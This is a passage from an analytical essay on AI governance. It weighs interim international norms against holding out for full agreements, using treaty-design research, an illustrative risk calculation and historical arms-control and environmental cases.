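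Inspection under a narrow rule can also prepare the parties for a broader one. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, reports results from her random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. Just over half provide for monitoring. Intergovernmental organisations help monitor 63% of the disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of the other security agreements. States that limit weapons therefore often accept an outside monitor, even though they generally guard military information closely.

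A small agreement from the sample shows how such a body can take on harder questions later. In 1974, Denmark and Sweden agreed to protect the Sound, the strait between them, from pollution. Koremenos (2009) explains in a working paper with the same title as the book that the two governments did not know how much pollution there was, how much the water could take, or which areas renewed their water poorly and would need their own rules. So they left a joint commission to define these areas after the agreement was signed. They also called for scientific investigations, which would lead to further decisions about agricultural waste and ferry traffic.

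States could do something similar with AI. Inspectors might begin by counting chips in declared data centres, and the parties could test the inspectors by hiding a few undeclared chips and seeing how many they found. After several years, each government would have evidence of how reliable the inspectors were and whether they leaked secrets, which would help it decide whether to let them examine training runs as well.

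But Denmark and Sweden were friendly neighbours, and neither could have gained power over the other by polluting the Sound. Inspectors who can count chips well may also be useless at finding improved algorithms. If governments took a clean report on chips as evidence that nothing dangerous was happening, monitoring would make secret progress easier. An interim agreement should at least require inspectors to report what they could not check.

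### Leaving claims open

A state may reject an interim rule because it fears that others will later treat its consent as a concession. For example, if a state that is behind in AI accepts a cap on computing power, others might argue five years later that it agreed to stay behind. A "without prejudice" clause is meant to prevent this by establishing that nothing the parties do under the rule will count for or against their claims in later negotiations. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has such a clause for territorial claims.

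The parties to an AI agreement could use an annex to record their competing claims, such as one state's demand for equal computing power and another's for a share in proportion to its investment. The annex could also state that the interim limits set no precedent for the final shares. The parties could then sign without first settling the dispute, and each government could tell critics at home that it had not given up its claim.

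The clause preserves a legal argument but not a disagreement point. If the leader earns more from AI during the interim period and spends the money on research, energy and alliances, it will be stronger when talks resume, regardless of the annex. The follower will still have its claim but be less able to press it. The clause therefore works best when the parties gain little from the disputed thing in the meantime. It suits a dispute over an asteroid's minerals, whose ownership negotiators could leave open for decades, better than one over AI chips, which earn money every day.

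A follower would be better protected if the parties also had to renegotiate the shares on a known date. States do this surprisingly often.

### Why states limit the length of agreements

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an end date is often what makes a commitment credible. States limited the duration of most of the 234 agreements in her sample, which date from 1925 to 2004. Over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Onderco reports in *Networked Nonproliferation*, citing Koremenos's earlier work, that about half of security treaties have an end date, with an average length of five years.

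Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. The exporting countries wanted to raise and stabilise the price of coffee by limiting exports, so each needed a quota, which also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that this dispute would have been intractable if the agreement had no end date. Because it had one, every state had an interest in keeping to the quotas for a few years and then bargaining again under the new conditions. The exporters changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last.

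The leader and the follower in AI have much the same quarrel over a cap on computing power. A five-year cap with a date for new talks would let both sign without agreeing on their shares in 2040. But AI differs from coffee in two important ways. A country that secretly exported extra coffee could make money but could not take permanent control of the market, as a country that secretly exceeded an AI cap might. The coffee agreement also relied on importing countries to police the quotas, and the United States helped because it feared that falling prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours and turn them away from it in the Cold War. An AI agreement might have no outsider with both the power and a reason to enforce it.

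Two formal models explain why end dates might help. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos considers states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains but find out as they use it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Renegotiation is worth less when outcomes vary more for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

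Noise could make it very hard to measure who gains from an interim rule on AI. Suppose a cap on computing power costs a country 2% of its yearly income from AI, while unrelated events move that income up or down by about 10% a year. Averaging over n years reduces the noise to 10/√n percent, so it would take a hundred years to reduce it to 1%, half the effect the government is trying to measure. If unrelated events moved income by only 2%, four years would be enough. Governments might therefore learn little from a first review after three or four years about who had gained from the rule, although they could still learn whether inspections worked.

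In the other model, an end date works as insurance. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicts that states will use end dates more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when renegotiation costs more. In a made-up case illustrating all three effects, two states share 10 a year from an agreement, but neither knows which of them the technology will favour. If they fix the terms forever, each has an even chance of getting 9 or 1. If they wait to see which of them it favours and then renegotiate an even split, each gets 5, less the cost of renegotiating.

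A state that cares only about its average income would pay nothing for the end date, because 9 and 1 also average 5. A cautious state, if it valued income by its square root, would find the gamble as good as a certain income of 4, because the average of √9 and √1 is 2, or √4. It would therefore pay up to 1 for the chance to renegotiate. If the possible outcomes were 10 and 0, it would pay up to 2.5.

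The weak point is the even split after renegotiation, because the state favoured by the technology has no obvious reason to give up its gains. It might do so if the other state could otherwise leave the agreement and cause serious harm. Without that threat, the state that most needs the insurance may benefit least from it.

Koremenos found strong support for these predictions in the sample, using separate teams to classify the problems states faced and the terms they chose. But a register of treaties contains only concluded deals, so it shows how states design agreements once they are willing to sign, not how often an end date would have saved talks that failed. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also substantially affect how long states make an agreement last. AI negotiators have fewer institutions to build on than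 negotiators over trade or nuclear weapons, so the pattern might not carry over.

Agreements with end dates seem to take less time to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one and other short-term agreements. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms that will last. Some of the difference may arise because states choose end dates for simpler subjects, so adding one to an AI treaty might not halve the negotiating time. The finding is still useful evidence that an interim norm would arrive sooner than a full agreement.

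### The expiry date as a threat

An expiry date forces the parties to talk because the rule lapses if they do nothing. It also gives a bargaining advantage to whichever party would lose less from a lapse. Suppose the leader would lose 10 and the follower 2 if an AI agreement ended. Renewing it avoids a total loss of 12. To share that gain evenly, the leader would have to transfer 4 to the follower, leaving each 6 better off than after a lapse. The follower could use this advantage to get the share of benefits it failed to get in the original deal. But if both sides exaggerate how little they would mind a lapse, they may lose a rule both wanted to keep.

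The NPT was initially limited to 25 years, largely because American allies in Europe feared for their security and their industries. An Italian delegate warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. By 1995, when the term was due to end, those allies had dropped their objections. Onderco recounts that the opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries that complained about slow progress towards nuclear disarmament. Critics proposed extending the treaty for successive periods or on conditions, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers. An expiry date can therefore give leverage to a party other than the one that asked for it.

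The threat also depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. Graham reports in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that some Third World countries claimed the NPT would expire automatically in 1995. The treaty's text required a conference to choose by majority between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so letting it lapse was not an option. An AI agreement should leave no room for this kind of dispute, because even a false belief that a rule is about to end could start a race.

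States will also disagree about how long an interim norm's first term should be. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it agrees to terms that are hard to leave. It would rather stay free to renegotiate once it is strong. A declining state would rather lock in terms now, since it will get worse ones at every renewal. The two may find it as hard to agree on the length of the norm as on the division of chips.

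Companies will respond to the expiry date as well. Finke points out that AI developers who don't expect the parties to renew an agreement could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that the renewal decision gives lobbyists a common target. If a new data centre takes a year to build, a five-year limit may restrain construction for only four. The parties could extend the limit to preparations, but that would make it harder to enforce.

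Elections complicate the timing further. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt study negotiations in which one government may lose office to a successor that may not honour what it signed. If a review is held a few months after an election, it could fall to ministers who campaigned against the rule. If it is held a few months before, the other parties might refuse to concede anything until they know who will win.

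An interim AI agreement could avoid a single dangerous expiry date by taking the form of what *Contracting on Time* (2005) calls an evergreen contract, which has no fixed end but which either side can terminate by giving notice. In a model of trade between two parties, such a contract can encourage investment as efficiently as a series of fixed-term contracts that the parties constantly renegotiate. An evergreen AI agreement would not lapse through inaction, but any party could threaten to give notice at any time. The notice period would have to be long enough for the others to protect themselves. However, the model concerns commercial partners with enforceable contracts, for whom a bad outcome means lost profit.

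### When a temporary rule becomes permanent

Some interim rules last because nobody wrote down an end date. Treaties are indefinite by default, and Koremenos notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that states may not withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on withdrawal or termination. If two governments call their rule temporary in speeches but leave an end date out of the treaty, the rule might therefore last until both agree to end it.

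Even an end date doesn't guarantee a new bargain. In 1995 the parties to the NPT made it permanent. The United States and Russia worked together to win over states without nuclear weapons, using persuasion, pressure and at times blackmail, according to *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025). The United States' European allies had agreed earlier and more willingly, partly because it had given them military assistance and security guarantees. Under an AI agreement, a leader might similarly get followers to make a temporary cap permanent by sharing its technology or by threatening to cut off their chips.

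Once a rule is permanent, parties that still want something from the leader no longer have a set date on which to demand it, and fewer people may care by then. By Fearon's reasoning, the calmer years under the rule also give each side more patience to hold out. Meanwhile, agencies and companies have organised themselves around the existing limits, and any change would cost some of them money.

An interim norm can become permanent or expire without having failed. If AI systems should never have authority over nuclear launch, a temporary ban does no harm by becoming permanent. Koremenos compares the end of the coffee agreements, after prices had recovered and the Latin American economies had diversified, to the end of treatment for a broken limb. A series of short agreements can also improve with use. The United States and Taiwan kept cooperating on American farm exports through four agreements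 signed between 1957 and 1967, changing the list of goods and their value each time. The fourth added supply periods, maximum quantities and terms for shipping payments.

The harm comes mainly when a temporary division of power becomes permanent. The parties can reduce this risk by setting different durations for different clauses. They might make the ban on AI control of nuclear launch indefinite but let the allocation of computing power expire after five years. A dispute over computing power would then not automatically put the ban at risk. This would work less well for a cap on the most dangerous training runs, since the safety rule itself determines who may build what. The parties might instead keep the total cap in force while renegotiating each party's share.

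### A thirty-year comparison

Whether an interim norm is worth having depends on how much danger it removes and on what follows it. A simple calculation with invented inputs can show how these combine over thirty years. Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 10% a year in a race, 3% a year under an interim norm and 1% a year under a full agreement, and that these risks never change. The chance of surviving all thirty years is the product of the chances of surviving each year.

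| Course of events | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out, then full agreement after year 5 | 0.90⁵ × 0.99²⁵ | 46% |
| Interim norm after year 1, then full agreement after year 8 | 0.90 × 0.97⁷ × 0.99²² | 58% |
| Interim norm after year 1, with nothing further | 0.90 × 0.97²⁹ | 37% |
| Hold out, with no agreement ever | 0.90³⁰ | 4% |

In this example, the interim route does better than holding out, even though its full agreement arrives three years later, because it avoids four years of racing, from the second year to the fifth. But if the interim norm never leads to full agreement, the extra 2% of risk in each later year eventually outweighs that early advantage.

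Adding up the yearly differences in risk gives an estimate of when this happens. In each of the four years, the norm cuts the risk by 7 percentage points compared with racing, for a total of 28 points. After year 5, it adds 2 points of risk a year compared with a full agreement, so the advantage lasts about fourteen years, until year 19. The exact calculation gives the same year. If the full agreement arrives at the end of year 19, survival is 0.90 × 0.97¹⁸ × 0.99¹¹, or 46.6%, slightly better than the 45.9% from holding out. If it arrives a year later, survival is 45.6%, slightly worse.

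With these risks, the better choice therefore depends on whether and when the interim norm leads to a full agreement, which nobody could know in advance. If the norm either leads to a full agreement after year 8 or stays in place for good, the chance that it leads to one must be above about 41% for the norm to do better than holding out, assuming that holding out is certain to succeed.

But holding out may fail too. Let p be the chance that it produces a full agreement after five years, and assume that otherwise the race continues for all thirty. Holding out is better than a permanent interim norm only if

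0.459p + 0.042(1 − p) > 0.372

This requires p to be above 0.330/0.417, or about 79%. Even a government that was sure the interim norm would never lead to a full agreement would need to be very confident in its negotiators to prefer holding out.

The answer also depends on the yearly risks. If cheating raised the true risk under the interim norm from 3% to 5%, the interim route would do better than a successful holdout only if the full agreement arrived by the end of year 10, instead of year 19. If the norm reduced the risk to 2%, it would be the better choice even if it were permanent, with a 50% chance of survival.

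The assumption that racing is equally risky every year matters most for the early years. If dangerous systems are still some way off, holding out for a while adds less risk. If racing carried a risk of only 4% a year during the first five years, a successful holdout would give 63% survival, and the interim route with full agreement after year 8 would give 62%. A government could reasonably hold out if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely soon and trusts that the talks will succeed, but not if it expects dangerous systems within a year or two.

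The same figures apply to an interim norm with an expiry date. Suppose the norm ends after year 8, and the parties then either sign a full agreement or race for the remaining 22 years. If they race, the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.97⁷ × 0.90²², or 7%. The deadline is better than a permanent interim norm only if it has more than a 59% chance of producing the full agreement. If the norm instead stays in force when talks fail, the parties can hold the same review without this risk, but they will feel less pressure to settle.

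## What earlier interim agreements led to

In the thirty-year comparison, the value of an interim norm depended largely on whether and how soon a fuller agreement followed. Over the past century, rival states have signed enough limited agreements to give some idea of how often fuller ones follow. A few quickly grew into broader agreements. Others stayed much the same for decades or ended without a replacement.

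### The ozone layer

Governments moved fastest on the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985 they promised to share research and measurements, but they could not agree on whether to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

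The convention restrained nothing, so it is poor evidence that interim restraint protects anyone during negotiations. The protocol is a better test, since it began with a limited cut and left the rest open. It let the parties vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the result binds even those who vote against. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They also settled part of the dispute about money after the rule was in force. India and China had stayed out, but both joined after the 1990 meeting set up a fund of up to $240 million over three years to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals.

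Each government reports its own production and trade. This would be weak verification on its own, but atmospheric measurements provide a check. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, and a UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

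But the conditions were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. No government thought that a lead in refrigerants would let it dominate the others.

### Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 the dispute had led an Argentine party to fire over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

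The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Under Article IV, no state gives up its territorial claim by signing, nothing done while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The original parties, and later members that do substantial research there, may send observers to any station at any time.

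More than sixty-five years after countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, its restraints still hold even though the territorial claims remain unsettled. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty despite fighting a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The parties have also reached agreements on narrower subjects, including seals in 1972 and marine life in 1980.

Mining was harder to agree on. Negotiators spent six years on a detailed convention to regulate it and finished in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it never took effect. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that bans mining, with special rules for reviewing the ban from 2048. They found it easier to agree on a prohibition than on how to regulate and share a resource.

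The Antarctic Treaty is the best example of an interim norm that works without leading to a full settlement. It is also an easy case, because Antarctica is remote and extremely expensive to exploit, so a state that keeps to the treaty gives up very little. No party has yet been able to gain a great deal by breaking it, whereas an AI developer's government might be able to within a year of signing an AI agreement.

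### Nuclear tests

The first restraint on nuclear testing was an informal moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with little warning, and it carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest explosion ever made. The moratorium had stopped tests for almost three years but had not prevented preparations for new ones, and President Kennedy complained that the Soviet government must have been preparing its tests while its diplomats were still negotiating.

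The three governments then tried for a permanent ban on all tests. They disagreed about underground explosions, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. In August 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

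None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China did not sign, but France stopped atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980. The treaty protected against radioactive fallout better than its membership would suggest.

The partial ban did much worse as a step towards a complete ban. Its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty took sixteen years to enter into force. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996, thirty-three years after the partial ban.

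The comprehensive treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

Fallout had frightened the public, and underground tests produced far less of it, so the partial ban plausibly reduced the pressure for a complete one, as Fearon's formula for delay would predict. But the dispute about inspections had already blocked a complete ban in 1963. If the three governments had held out for one, they might have kept testing in the open air for years. The record since 1996 also suggests that formal ratification matters less than it seems to. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea carried out declared nuclear tests, and a worldwide monitoring network detected all six. The network is planned to have more than 300 stations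 and laboratories, most of which are now operating.

### From battleships to New START

Arms ceilings can shift competition to weapons they don't cap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could keep. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them, up to the permitted size. The three largest naval powers capped cruisers too in 1930, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

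The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), had a similar gap. It froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years but left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. Each side used satellites to count the other's silos and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

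Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile. The United States put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads. Over the next decade, both countries added thousands of warheads while staying within the agreement's limits on launchers. The freeze on launchers prevented a race to build silos, and each side had a much better idea of what it faced, but the freeze could not stop the growth in destructive power.

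The unequal totals did not become permanent. The agreement stated that its limits would not prejudice the terms of later agreements, and the US Congress asked for equal numbers next time. SALT II, signed in 1979, gave both sides the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Senate never voted on it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments still said they would respect its terms, but the United States abandoned them in 1986. In 1991, nineteen years after the interim agreement, the two presidents signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which required deep cuts and on-site inspections.

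Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit this series of agreements with dramatic reductions in both stockpiles since the end of the Cold War. The timing only partly supports this claim, because the steepest cuts came after the Soviet Union had begun to collapse. The agreements may have organised and verified cuts that both governments already wanted.

The last treaty in the series, New START, took effect in February 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, the Kyiv Independent reports. Each could also inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) explains that the treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. The parties extended it in 2021, two days before the limits would have lapsed.

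By then inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic. They never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a compliance report for 2024 in which the United States judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of the year. Inspections would have given the United States a better chance of finding out whether it had. The treaty's limits therefore stayed in force for several years after the parties had lost much of their ability to check compliance.

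New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump first said that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but later called the treaty badly negotiated and declined to extend it. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued, according to RFE/RL, that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer suited a world with several. He meant mainly China, whose growing arsenal the treaty had never covered. An AI rule between two leading states could fail in the same way if a third caught up.

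*After New START* (2026) describes New START's expiry as the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries had no legally binding limits on their strategic forces. This slightly overstates how continuous the earlier limits were. The 1972 agreement ran out in October 1977, and START I did not take effect until December 1994. Between those dates, any limits on offensive weapons rested on political promises. A treaty on missile defence was in force throughout, and both governments kept negotiating for most of that time, so a lapse in the legal limits need not end restraint or talks.

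The two countries have faced four expiry dates. In 1977 they announced they would keep observing the old limits while they negotiated. In 2009 they let START I expire and signed its successor four months later. In 2021 they extended that treaty, and when it expired in 2026 they had no replacement ready. Each deadline focused attention, but governments that did not want a new treaty could let it pass.

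Talks did not stop completely in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking about a follow-on agreement, and according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States proposed talks with several nuclear powers. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the United States and Russia had lost both their data exchange and the commission where they discussed disputes. Negotiators would have to rebuild these before they could rely on any new limits.

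### Two interim deals in the Middle East

The interim nuclear deal with Iran led to a full deal, as its negotiators had hoped. In November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed to temporary terms for six months while they negotiated the full deal. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted its stock of about 200 kg enriched to nearly 20%, and installed no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return it received limited sanctions relief, valued by the White House at about $7 billion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the main enrichment plants daily. The parties left open how much enrichment Iran could keep in the long run and when the main sanctions would end.

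In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed to freeze parts of Iran's nuclear program while they negotiated a full deal. They missed their deadlines and extended the freeze repeatedly, but reached the full deal in July 2015, less than twenty months later. Iran then cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

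The freeze helped because neither side gained much from delay. Iran could not improve its position by enriching more uranium during the talks, and it wanted the remaining sanctions lifted.

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the full deal and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. By May 2025 it had just over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June, and the UN sanctions returned in September.

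The full deal covered only the nuclear question, not Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and some of its nuclear limits expired after ten or fifteen years. Trump gave these as reasons for leaving. A broader deal would have been much harder to reach by 2015, and the next American government could have left that one too, although someone who favours full agreement could argue that it would have survived. The collapse is stronger evidence against relying on promises that bind only the government that makes them than against starting with an interim agreement.

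In the Oslo Accords, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) tried to use an interim period to build trust. They signed the first accord in September 1993. The two sides recognised each other, the PLO renounced violence, and Israel agreed to transfer some powers to a new Palestinian authority. The interim period began in May 1994 and was to last five years. They postponed the questions of Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements and borders, and said that nothing agreed for the interim period should prejudge the answers.

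The accords did not expressly forbid Israel to expand its settlements on the disputed land, and the number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Palestinian groups that rejected the accords killed Israelis in a series of bombings, an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians at a mosque in Hebron, and another Israeli opponent of the accords assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Joint committees handled complaints, and no outside body could rule on whether either side had violated the accords.

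The five-year interim period ended in May 1999 without a settlement. Talks at Camp David failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began that September. The temporary division of the West Bank nevertheless remained, with the Palestinian Authority in full control of about 18% of the territory and Israel keeping full control of about 60%.

Some conclude from Oslo that the parties should have resolved the hardest questions first, before opponents had time to organise and Israeli settlements could grow. Others think no leader on either side could have signed a final agreement in 1993, so the alternative was no agreement at all. The events fit both readings. Oslo does show that a clause protecting later claims is little use if one side can keep changing the thing in dispute. The freeze in Iran largely prevented such changes.

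### Evidence from ceasefires

Ceasefires, unlike famous treaties, are numerous enough to study statistically. A ceasefire differs from an AI norm, but it also requires enemies to hold back before they have settled their dispute, often under monitoring.

*Scraps of Paper?* (2003), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, examined how long peace lasted after wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. Fortna wanted to explain why, in her account, peace has often faltered between India and Pakistan but has held between the two Koreas despite constant tension. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will end at each moment, given that it has lasted until then, and how much particular features raise or lower that risk. She found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and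 how strong the two sides were. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outside powers and joint commissions for disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. It also found that peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government, though this effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet rather than a democracy. AI rivals can hardly use this method, since imposing a government on a nuclear power is one of the things they would want a norm to prevent.

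It is hard to choose between these findings partly because states do not sign strong agreements at random. Fortna's *Peace Time* argues that they usually put more effort into agreements when peace is hardest to keep. This could hide a real benefit of strong agreements. Suppose there are 100 ceasefires, half of them between bitter enemies, and a strong agreement halves the risk of a new war, from 40% to 20% between bitter enemies and from 10% to 5% between the others. If 40 of the pairs of bitter enemies and 10 of the other pairs sign strong agreements, and the rest sign weak ones, war returns in 17% of the cases with a strong agreement and 16% of those with a weak one, so strong agreements look useless even though each one halves the risk.

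Statistical controls can correct for this only if they measure how bitter the enemies are. The bias could also run the other way if states that already intend to keep the peace are more willing to accept inspectors. Fortna's result is enough reason to include monitoring and a dispute commission in an AI agreement, since both cost little compared with a war. But given Lo and colleagues' result, it would be unwise to count on a particular gain from them.

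Civil wars provide many more cases. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, an average of about 20 per conflict, so most were followed by another in the same conflict. The count includes verbal and one-sided declarations as well as detailed written agreements.

Clayton and Sticher's *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* compared three designs of written ceasefire, using agreements from 1990 to 2019. According to PeaceRep's summary, *PA-X Data featured in new analysis of ceasefire design and effectiveness*, a cessation of hostilities is little more than a promise to stop fighting, a preliminary ceasefire adds some way to check compliance, and a definitive ceasefire also deals with the substance of the dispute and with disbanding forces.

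PeaceRep reports that provisions on the substance of the dispute and on demobilisation were important in making ceasefires last. This gives some support to those who want a full agreement on AI first. But parties usually reach a definitive ceasefire near the end of a peace process, when they have already settled much of their dispute. This earlier progress probably accounts for some of the extra durability, and enemies could not have gained that part by signing the longer text at the start.

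### How much a few cases can show

By one count, three of the seven diplomatic histories led to a broader agreement on the same subject that took effect within ten years of the first one. These were ozone, Iran and the naval powers, whose 1930 treaty added cruisers. Antarctica, nuclear tests, SALT I and Oslo did not. The resulting rate of 43% is almost the same as the 41% that an interim norm needed in the thirty-year comparison to be worth more than holding out.

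That match is a coincidence. Even if the seven cases were a random sample, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 82% for the true rate. The count also depends on how success is defined. If success meant a broader agreement that still works today, the Iranian and naval cases would no longer count, while Antarctica would, because of the 1991 protocol. Most of these broader agreements were also much narrower than the full agreement in the comparison.

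The seven are not a random sample either, because people remember them for their importance and each began with governments willing to sign something. *Costs and Cover*, which analyses the same period as Clayton and colleagues' data, finds that ceasefires in civil wars are more likely when violence is intense, when the parties lack international support or when mediation gives leaders political cover. This suggests that restraint tends to come when fighting is already doing harm. Rivals in AI would have to accept restraint before the main harm occurred, so cases that began after a war or a frightening crisis may make agreement look easier than it will be.

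Interim agreements should also be compared with attempts to settle everything first. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither would give way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Negotiations on the law of the sea, which treated fishing, navigation and seabed mining as one package, were more successful. They began in 1973 and produced a convention in 1982, but it took effect only in 1994, after governments had rewritten the rules on mining, and the United States has never joined.

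These two cases make holding out for full agreement look slow, but a limited nuclear agreement might also have failed in 1946. The histories can still refute general claims. Interim rules do not always end negotiation, since the ozone and Iranian rules led to more of it, and Oslo shows that they do not reliably lead to a settlement. Comparing Iran with Oslo is also informative, despite the small number of cases, because what was in dispute barely changed during the Iranian talks but kept changing during the Oslo talks. The contrast fits the reasoning about disagreement points, although the two cases differed in many other ways.

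### What is different about AI

The most important difference is speed. A five-year freeze on missile launchers made sense when a new missile or submarine took many years to design and build. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at about four months. Software can change even faster. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after five years a cap signed today would allow systems that now need 32 times the capped amount. This would repeat the problem with warheads after 1972, but in a form that satellites could not detect. Scientists took about six years to detect the CFC-11 cheating, which was soon enough for the ozone layer but would probably be far too late for an AI race.

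Governments owned the missiles, the warships and the test sites, so a government that signed a limit could carry it out itself. The closest precedent for a technology in private hands is CFCs, but their largest producer, DuPont, could hope to sell the replacement. An AI company asked to stop training larger models would give up its main product, with no obvious substitute to sell. It would have more reason than DuPont to lobby against the rule and look for ways around it.

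The other large difference is that AI is harder to inspect. Most of the rules that held well concerned things that people could see or measure from a distance, such as silos, atmospheric explosions and gases in the air. Iran's centrifuges were easier to hide, but inspectors could count them and take swabs for traces of uranium. A trained model has no comparable physical trace. Someone can copy it onto a few drives, and an inspector who looked at every file might still not recognise what it could do. Large data centres are the nearest equivalent to silos, because they are visible and use a great deal of electricity, so the record of earlier agreements supports rules about computing hardware more than rules about algorithms.

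Detecting a breach would also be less useful in an AI agreement than it was with Iran. Nearly six years passed between Iran's first breach in 2019 and the bombing of its nuclear plants, and the other powers spent much of that time trying to restore the deal. If someone published a dangerous model's weights, governments would have no such period in which to respond.

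## Interim arrangements proposed for advanced AI

Earlier agreements held best when they limited things that inspectors could see and count, and the most detailed proposals for AI start with the chips that developers use for training. Other proposals would have one country or a few companies slow down first, or would rely on threats or resilience instead of an agreement. The proposals differ in what they forbid or require, whom they bind, what they leave open, and how they end or expand.

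### A halt on frontier training

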